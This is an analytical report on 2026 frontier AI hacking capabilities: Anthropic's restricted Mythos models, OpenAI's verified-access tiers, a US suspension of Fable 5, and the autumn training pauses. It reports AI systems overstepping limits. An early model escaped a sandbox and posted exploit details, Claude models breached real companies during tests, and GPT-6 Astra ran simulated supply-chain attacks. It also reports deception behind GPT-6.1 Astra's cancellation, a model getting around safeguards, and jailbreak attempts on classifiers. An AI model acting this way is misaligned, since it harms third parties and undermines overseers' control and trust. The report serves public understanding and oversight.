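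The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. It includes minor flaws, and 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, judging 94 percent of those to be real.

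There are too few people to fix the flaws being found. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes maintainers as under more stress than ever, partly because of floods of AI-generated bug reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. By June, the company said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

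Not every patch resulted from the programme. VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about vulnerabilities, noticed that some fixes were older than Anthropic's reports. In one case another company, AISLE, had already found the flaw and supplied the fix. This means that other tools can find some of the same flaws.

A patch also protects only the people who install it, and many organisations take weeks to do so. Publishing a patch can show attackers where to look, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in Windows.

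In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the British institute had estimated in February that AI systems' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. The head start has therefore probably helped the large partners a good deal, and open-source projects much less.

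### Who had the model, and how safely

Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Claude Mythos Preview and used misuse classifiers to monitor their requests. It did not use the classifiers to block requests, so that defenders could work freely. Someone who stole a partner's access key would therefore have been monitored, but the classifiers would not have automatically blocked their requests. Anthropic's September cases include one failed attempt to access an unreleased Claude model, but no intrusion that used a Mythos model.

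Information can leak without being stolen. In one internal test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and contact a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic reported no behaviour this severe in the final version, but still warned partners not to use it where a reckless action could do lasting harm.

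The first partners were mostly American technology companies. They were a sensible place to start because flaws in their products affect billions of people, but the list left out most of the organisations that run essential services. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards first. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

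Even this wider group doesn't include organisations like the breached Mexican agencies. Such organisations benefit only if a supplier fixes a flaw and they install the update. Searching for unknown flaws also doesn't fix the old weaknesses and stolen passwords used in most of the attacks in the earlier sections. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

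### Doubts about Anthropic's motives and authority

A private company decided whose software would get this protection first. Its choices included security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which gained an advantage over competitors it did not choose. Foreign governments had little say. CMS, citing Politico, wrote that the European Union had largely been left out of discussions about the model and that it was unclear whether the EU's AI Office had access to it.

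Anthropic answered that it had consulted the American government, and conceded that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work. Six months later Anthropic was still running the programme, but a company that discovers a danger before anyone else can hardly wait for an institution that does not yet exist.

Others suspected marketing. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

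Schneier was right about the patches. His claim about the model concerns finding flaws, and Anthropic agrees that publicly available models can find large numbers of them. Its case for withholding Mythos Preview depends more on the model's ability to exploit flaws and carry out long attacks, where the Firefox results and the British institute's test both show a clear lead over Opus 4.6. Anthropic also had an ordinary reason to keep the flaws secret, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It posted cryptographic hashes of its findings so that outsiders could later check that it had not invented them after the fact, and by November it had published details of some.

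There is little evidence that Anthropic withheld the model because it lacked the computers to serve everyone, though some suspected this. In louiereederson's forum thread on the May progress report, an anonymous commenter wondered whether the model would become safe just as new computing capacity arrived. Anthropic was certainly short of capacity in June. When it released a model of this class to the public, it planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. That model cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview.

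A shortage could therefore have made withholding the model easier. It does not explain why Anthropic, when it did release a model, blocked the hacking abilities and put up with complaints from honest users. Higher prices or a waiting list would have dealt with a shortage without annoying security researchers.

### General release as Claude Fable

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Selected defenders got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the security restrictions lifted. Anthropic's launch announcement describes the new safeguards.

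The classifiers redirect suspect requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and they cover surveying targets and moving through networks as well as writing exploits. In Anthropic's tests, which blocked these requests outright instead of redirecting them, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. Participants in an outside competition did try, for more than 1,000 hours in total, and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. The British institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

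Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even for business customers. This lets its investigators look for attacks spread over many requests.

According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks while the classifiers work. So Anthropic released the new model's general abilities to the public but continued to withhold most of its hacking skill. The restriction now depended on software that sorts requests rather than on a list of customers, as it had in April.

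On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed sufficiently robust safeguards. Only a week later, it called its own robust enough for a general release. It had been improving them for months, so the final tests may have fallen between the two statements. But *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first, and Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model quickly.

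### The government steps in

Three days after the release, the American government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard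 across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

This argument about uplift is a good one if Anthropic described the evidence correctly. But the government's letter gave no specifics about its concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

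On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter allowing a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the letter as the start of a system in which the government controls the release of the most advanced models. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic was working with officials on a framework for future cases.

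The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the method Amazon found, and users regained access the next day. However, RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reports that some routine coding and debugging would now go to Opus 4.8 instead.

In October Anthropic replaced the single list of Glasswing partners with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply. The levels cover its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, and the original partners move to the Specialized Access level. OpenAI has built a similar system. By October developers were also deciding whether to release still stronger models, and they delayed or cancelled some of them that autumn.

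### Measured capability or past misuse

Anthropic justified the April decision by what the model did in tests. The system card's section on the release cites the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, but not the Chinese espionage campaign or any other misuse of Claude. The launch announcement mentions attacks by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but only as general background.

Past misuse may still have influenced Anthropic's view of what its safeguards could withstand. By April the company knew that attackers could split an operation into innocent-looking tasks. Keeping records for 30 days would be a natural response, but Anthropic did not publicly link this measure to past misuse.

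Anthropic's treatment of its older models is better evidence. Attackers had repeatedly misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, yet Anthropic kept those families on general sale. If Anthropic had been restricting models based on past misuse, these would have been the obvious ones to restrict. It instead withheld a new model with no public record of criminal use, because of what its tests suggested criminals could do with it.

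## OpenAI's access tiers for verified defenders

Anthropic dealt with the danger of Claude Mythos Preview by choosing which organisations could use it. Two months earlier, OpenAI had begun letting its models do more security work for people who had proved who they were, while still selling the models to everyone.

The programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a pilot on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents it as a response to the dual-use problem, in which safeguards against attacks also block honest security work. Verified users would face fewer of these blocks. OpenAI still prohibited everyone from stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

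On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded the programme and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) bases the programme on the principle that risk depends on who is asking and why, as well as on what the model can do. A developer that knows more about a user can therefore allow that user more. OpenAI also wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a comment on Project Glasswing, though the post doesn't name it.

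### The three tiers of May 2026

By 7 May the programme had three levels, described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

| Tier | Who could use it | Work it allowed | What it still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | Any user | Reviewing and patching code | Many dual-use requests, such as writing a working exploit |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified individuals and approved organisations | Analysing malware, confirming flaws and checking patches | Attacks on live or third-party systems, credential theft, hiding inside a network |
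| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group, chiefly defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised penetration testing | Many of the most advanced requests, as a later test showed |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. OpenAI recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access to most defenders. The tiers therefore differed more in which tasks they permitted than in how capable the models were.

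Verified accounts are attractive to thieves. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals using its most capable and permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant login. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resisted phishing.

An example in OpenAI's announcement shows how the tiers differ. A user points to a published flaw in widely used software and asks for a working exploit to demonstrate it. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. With Trusted Access, it writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable program to test it on.

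The user then asks for a test of the exploit on a live server at a named address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refuses and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and confirms it works on a local test service.

A defender might have a good reason to ask, because the surest way to check a patch is to try the attack again. But the request doesn't show who owns the server. GPT-5.5-Cyber answered differently because of the account's tier, so when OpenAI approved the account, it in effect decided to trust that the user would have the owner's permission.

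### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

Trusted Access is now part of Daybreak, a wider set of security products that OpenAI launched in May. In August the company renamed the upper tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions, and Red adds models trained for offensive testing, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

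| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The Blue tier turns off the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the completion rate on offensive tasks rose by only half a percentage point because the model had also learned to refuse them. For offensive work, verifying users therefore achieves little unless the developer also trains a model that refuses less. The test doesn't cover the routine defensive work that Blue is meant for, where the filters may have been the main obstacle.

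OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company rates the model Critical, the top level for hacking ability on its own risk scale, and at first gave it only to selected Red customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Google similarly offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual security restrictions.

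Individuals' access has narrowed as the models have improved. In August, OpenAI said approved individuals could have either tier. By late November, its help page said they could not apply for Red, though a few had it as an exception. Blue still reduced refusals on several earlier models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest general model.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started a similar programme in April with the release of Claude Opus 4.7. That month, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) gave a security tester's account of running into the new safeguards during research with Claude Code. The programme had one level of access until October, when Anthropic introduced three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms.

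| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
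| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

No tier permits extortion, the mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic also requires members to let it keep records of their use, with exceptions for some organisations.

Anthropic's three tiers allow different work, but all include its Mythos models. An open-source maintainer with a paid account and a passport can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. The same person could get Daybreak Blue from OpenAI, but not OpenAI's specialised models.

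For offensive work, Anthropic requires a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation to have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. This is reasonable for an established firm, but it shuts out a new one, however good its staff are.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

Relaxed restrictions make a verified account more valuable to thieves. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed about 63 times as many advanced requests as GPT-5.6 Sol did with standard safeguards, and anyone who took over a Red account would get the same benefit.

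A phishing-resistant login stops attackers who trick a user into revealing a password. Since September, OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to use a physical security key, which is even harder to steal remotely. But neither protects against a stolen access key or a copied installation like the one the novice in the OALABS case used.

Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their access keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys from them on 15 December. One group in Anthropic's September report used a stolen key for about three weeks, so a seven-day limit would have shortened that by at least two weeks. OpenAI goes further with GPT-6 Cyber, which by default accepts requests from customers' software only if they come from approved networks. A stolen key therefore won't work on the thief's own computer, although an intruder inside the customer's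 network could still use it.

None of this stops a dishonest person who passes the checks under their own name. The ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have earned rewards for reporting flaws might have passed them this way. Anthropic requires organisations in its two upper tiers to confirm that they run background checks, but such checks mostly find people who have already been caught.

Identity checks are more useful as a deterrent. A criminal who has submitted a passport and agreed to have their sessions recorded takes a much bigger risk than one with a throwaway account. The checks won't deter a spy whose government supplied the documents and would never extradite them.

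### Defenders who cannot qualify

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects those companies depend on cannot afford them. Independent maintainers then receive large numbers of reports generated by other people's tools.

That is too harsh on Anthropic, which accepts maintainers as individuals. OpenAI also gives selected maintainers a separate tool for finding and fixing flaws, and its *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. A small organisation may not need its own account, since Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that firms such as IBM and CrowdStrike can build OpenAI's models into services for their customers. But a town's water company still has to pay for the service and have someone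 to install the fixes.

The objection is stronger for offensive testing, because an independent researcher who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable can't apply for the relevant tier at either company.

Defenders outside the United States face a further problem. According to an October version of its rules, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but an honest hospital cannot control its government. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation with the American government, so a foreign company that tests power grids may depend on officials who have no obligation to it.

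In April OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" for access. By June, the criteria on its help page included an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves the company a lot of discretion. Some discretion is hard to avoid, because a criminal could prepare for any fully published test. But discretion also brings OpenAI closer to the central decision-making it had criticised.

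### Checking that a test is authorised

An AI developer can verify a user's identity much more easily than the user's permission to attack a particular server. OpenAI's rules allow users to test only systems they own or have explicit authority to test, and make users responsible for complying. Anthropic asks a customer's in-house red team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Both companies rely mostly on the customer's word that a test is authorized.

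Training a model to stay within the targets its user sets reduces unsanctioned action, but it doesn't stop an attacker from entering somebody else's network as the target. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber this way after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July while pursuing an assigned task. In a test full of tempting but forbidden targets, the model strayed in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Riley reports that explicit safety instructions brought the rate to zero.

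Developers could ask for proof that a system's owner has agreed to the test. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already make applicants show that they control the address, for example by placing a code on the site. A penetration tester's client could do the same before a model attacked anything there. This check would not work for every internal machine, and an intruder who already controlled the site could pass it, but it would catch someone who typed in a stranger's address. In May OpenAI wrote that wider access required more confidence in which systems users were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

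### Missing figures

Neither company has published the data needed to judge how well its programme works. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams", but that was an aim, not an enrolment count. Anthropic gives only limits on users per organisation, though it says high demand is delaying Red Team reviews.

There is no published rate of wrongful refusals either. The closest figure is GPT-5.5-Cyber's 57.3 percent completion rate on advanced requests, so a model reserved for vetted users failed to complete more than two in five. OpenAI wrote the test, and its mix of requests may not match what testers ask for. OpenAI also says security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier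 ones. It concedes that they can obstruct honest users but does not estimate how many.

Verification can also go wrong. In August OpenAI corrected a fault in its process and removed some individuals' access to Blue. It apologised, but did not say how many people lost access and invited only some of them to reapply. At the time, people who failed verification could not retry or appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

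The most important missing figure is how much verified users abuse their access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* page says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a count of verified accounts it has banned. Anthropic's September finding of no malicious activity on its Mythos models covers a period before individuals could apply to use them. Each company could publish the number of applications, approvals, successful complaints and bans every quarter without helping attackers.

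### Tiers or withholding

Withholding Mythos Preview kept its hacking ability from nearly everyone, but it also denied the public its ordinary programming ability. Most of the defenders who might have used the model got no direct benefit. Access tiers let OpenAI sell GPT-5.5 to anyone while reserving the riskier work for people it had verified.

Giving more defenders access also creates more accounts that attackers could use. Suppose, with an invented rate, that one verified account in a thousand ends up being used by an attacker each year. A programme with 50 accounts would lose one every 20 years on average, while a programme with 5,000 would lose five a year. Honest users also have to hand over identity documents, let the developer keep records of their work and wait for approval. A short list of partners imposes these requirements on far fewer people.

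Whether five lost accounts a year is tolerable depends on the model. GPT-5.5-Cyber could do little that GPT-5.5 could not, so a thief would mainly have gained fewer refusals, and the benefit to thousands of defenders could reasonably outweigh that. A thief with access to a model rated Critical could do much more damage before anyone noticed. OpenAI seems to agree, because it gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group first and planned to admit the other Red customers over several weeks, which makes the top of its tiers much like Project Glasswing.

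## The releases cancelled and delayed in autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that a model had broken into a real company without any user wanting it to. Access lists and identity checks do little to prevent this, because they protect against dangerous users. Over the following months, the two companies paused, delayed or cancelled work on several models. Most of these decisions concerned the models' own behaviour, and one clearly concerned possible misuse by criminals.

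### The July test escapes

After OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. According to *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving real organisations, or about one for every 47,000 runs.

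In each case, Claude was doing a practice exercise that involved retrieving hidden information from a simulated network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in the set-up by Irregular, an outside testing firm.

Claude Opus 4.7 got into the database of a company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and carried on after seeing evidence that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed, and it obtained a security company's credentials. An internal research model got into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. None of the three organisations had detected the intrusion before Anthropic tried to contact them.

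These were unsanctioned actions rather than misuse. The testers had asked for an attack only on a practice network, and nobody involved wanted a real company's data, so Anthropic had no criminal to identify or account to ban. Anthropic later stated that it found no malicious activity on its Fable or Mythos models, but that statement was about users, and a Mythos model had already compromised real systems without a malicious user.

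Anthropic called the incidents more of an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to get a model to behave as people intend). The faulty set-up explains how Claude reached the real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 kept going. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, was encouraged that Anthropic had looked for such cases and disclosed them quickly, but worried that nobody seemed to have been monitoring the tests during the runs. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before the company announced it.

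The AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own tests. In an August statement, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while trying to get into one of the institute's practice networks. The institute had given the model internet access so that it could download tools. The model's instructions listed which networks it could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how it could use the internet. The institute thinks this omission may have contributed to the model's actions. A human tester would probably have understood that permission to download tools does not include permission to attack third parties.

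### The summer pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work on models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause.

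About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused too, stopping training of unreleased models for several weeks after two of the incidents reported in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The dates suggest that this pause was under way or had just ended when the company was explaining why it didn't need one.

Anthropic also stopped outside firms from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had resumed the in-house tests with new precautions by the time of the announcement, but Gizmodo noted that the company gave no date for resuming the outside ones. Stopping these tests prevents further escapes but leaves the company knowing less about what its next model can do.

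### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It released the model even though, as Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, this was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for hacking ability.

That same month OpenAI cancelled the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing deception and actions beyond the scope of what the model had permission to do. Neither reason concerns misuse. The two problems are worse together than either would be alone, because people who supervise an agent rely partly on its account of what it has done. They can correct an agent that oversteps and reports it honestly, but they may never find out if it also hides what it did.

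OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) does not name the model, so it is unclear whether it was GPT-6.1 Astra.

The best independent evidence on this kind of behaviour concerns the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Before Astra's release, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment when asked to complete a hacking exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole setting, so Astra could not touch any real system. AISI also turned off Astra's misuse classifiers to see what it would attempt if nothing stopped it.

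Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they depend on, in 29.2 percent of the simulations. The rate for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 percent.

OpenAI had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In its own tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, because an overall rate can hide a problem in one kind of task. To illustrate with invented proportions, suppose that 95 percent of a company's tests are ordinary tasks, on which the violation rate falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, and the other 5 percent are hacking exercises, on which it rises from 6.3 percent to 29.2 percent. The overall rate would still fall, from 4.1 percent to 3.4 percent, even though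 the model had become much worse at the task that matters most here. On 9 September OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The 29.2 percent figure does not estimate how often the model would attack strangers in normal use, because the institute chose situations like those in which models had already gone wrong and removed a safeguard that customers' requests would have to pass. A model may also attack more freely if it realizes that its surroundings are simulated. That would not rule out real attacks, since Mythos 5 had reasoned that it was in a simulation while it was compromising real systems.

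OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on a new practice network, the institute's hardest so far, with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both models found a way through it with their safeguards off. So the cancellation did not limit how much hacking ability OpenAI would release. The company rejected one model for its behaviour and continued to sell others that were, if misused, at least as dangerous as anything attackers had used in 2025.

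### What Anthropic delayed in November

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. In a policy document quoted by PC Gamer, it argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with the models. He listed misuse for cyberattacks among those risks and linked to Anthropic's September report.

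Amodei announced Anthropic's own delays on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay describes separate delays to release, internal use and training, and gives a six-week figure only for training. News reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a training delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) combined the two and reported a six-week delay to a release.

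In a passage that Johnson quotes, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". The company had found that its classifiers did not yet meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. Amodei did not attribute the delays to a particular crime. As with Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic was comparing a new model's abilities with the safeguards available for it, but this time it named the safeguard that had to improve.

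Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The July incidents show why a developer might do this. They happened during tests, and one involved a model that Anthropic used only for research, so holding back a public launch would not have prevented it.

The six-week delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph about the delay. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters that make up a model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with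 its progress by January.

Better alignment would reduce unsanctioned actions. Better security for the weights is partly a defence against misuse, because a thief who copied them could run the model outside Anthropic's control. Still, delaying pretraining does not affect today's attackers or defenders, since the model does not exist yet, whereas holding back a finished model affects both immediately.

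Some readers doubted that the training delay had set Anthropic back much. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using the pause as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Outside evaluators could be a better check. Anthropic has given some, including the research group METR, access to its models similar to an employee's. If that access extends to training schedules, they could say whether Anthropic had planned to start training earlier and what it did with its computers instead.

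Anthropic's financial motives have also drawn suspicion. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that an earlier call for a slowdown had come days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. The November essay came 11 days after those shares began trading, so it can't have been meant to help sell them. A listed company still benefits financially from a reputation for caution, but it would also benefit from releasing a model six weeks earlier. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

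### The proposal for government-ordered pauses

Amodei also proposed a law that would let the government stop a developer from releasing, training or internally using a model that presented an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a defined administrative process for such orders, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That sounds like a response to June, when export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, officials complained that Amodei had not taken their concern seriously enough when they called, because he explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. A formal process would give a company a proper chance to make that argument, but it would also take longer, which matters if attackers are already bypassing the safeguards.

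Amodei considered two ways to slow development. One is to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. The other is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. He is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to make their models safer. He suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is justified.

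Eli Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, prefers a cap. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, and thinks this is better than trusting companies to judge their own work. But he expects that disputes over these decisions will be unavoidable, because the science of assessing risk is too immature to settle them.

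The results for GPT-6 Astra illustrate his point. An official deciding whether OpenAI could train a successor would have had two sets of tests by competent testers, one showing that Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor and the other that it attacked outsiders more often. A cap on computing power would avoid that argument, because an inspector would only have to measure how much a company used. But it would restrict careful and careless companies equally, and a company could not earn more computing power by building better classifiers.

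Lifland also estimates that the six-week pretraining delay will put off dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay and the company can begin the postponed training with better methods. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two months.

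These estimates measure only how much later dangerous models would arrive, not how much safer they would be when they did. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if the next model arrived only three days late.

Lifland's larger objection is that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front and setting an example for others. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think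 the example justifies the extra speed that a leading company adds to the race. But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should let states go further in most areas and not weaken companies' liability for harm.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay later the same day. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits, which could change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

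Much of this debate is about losing control of future models. A training pause would do little about the intrusions described in earlier sections, because those attackers used models that were already on sale. A pause could keep a stronger model from reaching them for a while, but a rule that no company may release a model until its misuse classifiers meet a tested standard would address that danger more directly. Unsanctioned actions by models are a better reason than misuse to give the government power over training and internal use, because a model can take them before any customer has access to it.

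### The decisions compared

A dash marks a detail that the accounts cited above do not give.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some model work, August | Safety concerns | – | – |
| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models, summer | Two incidents reported in July | Several weeks | – |
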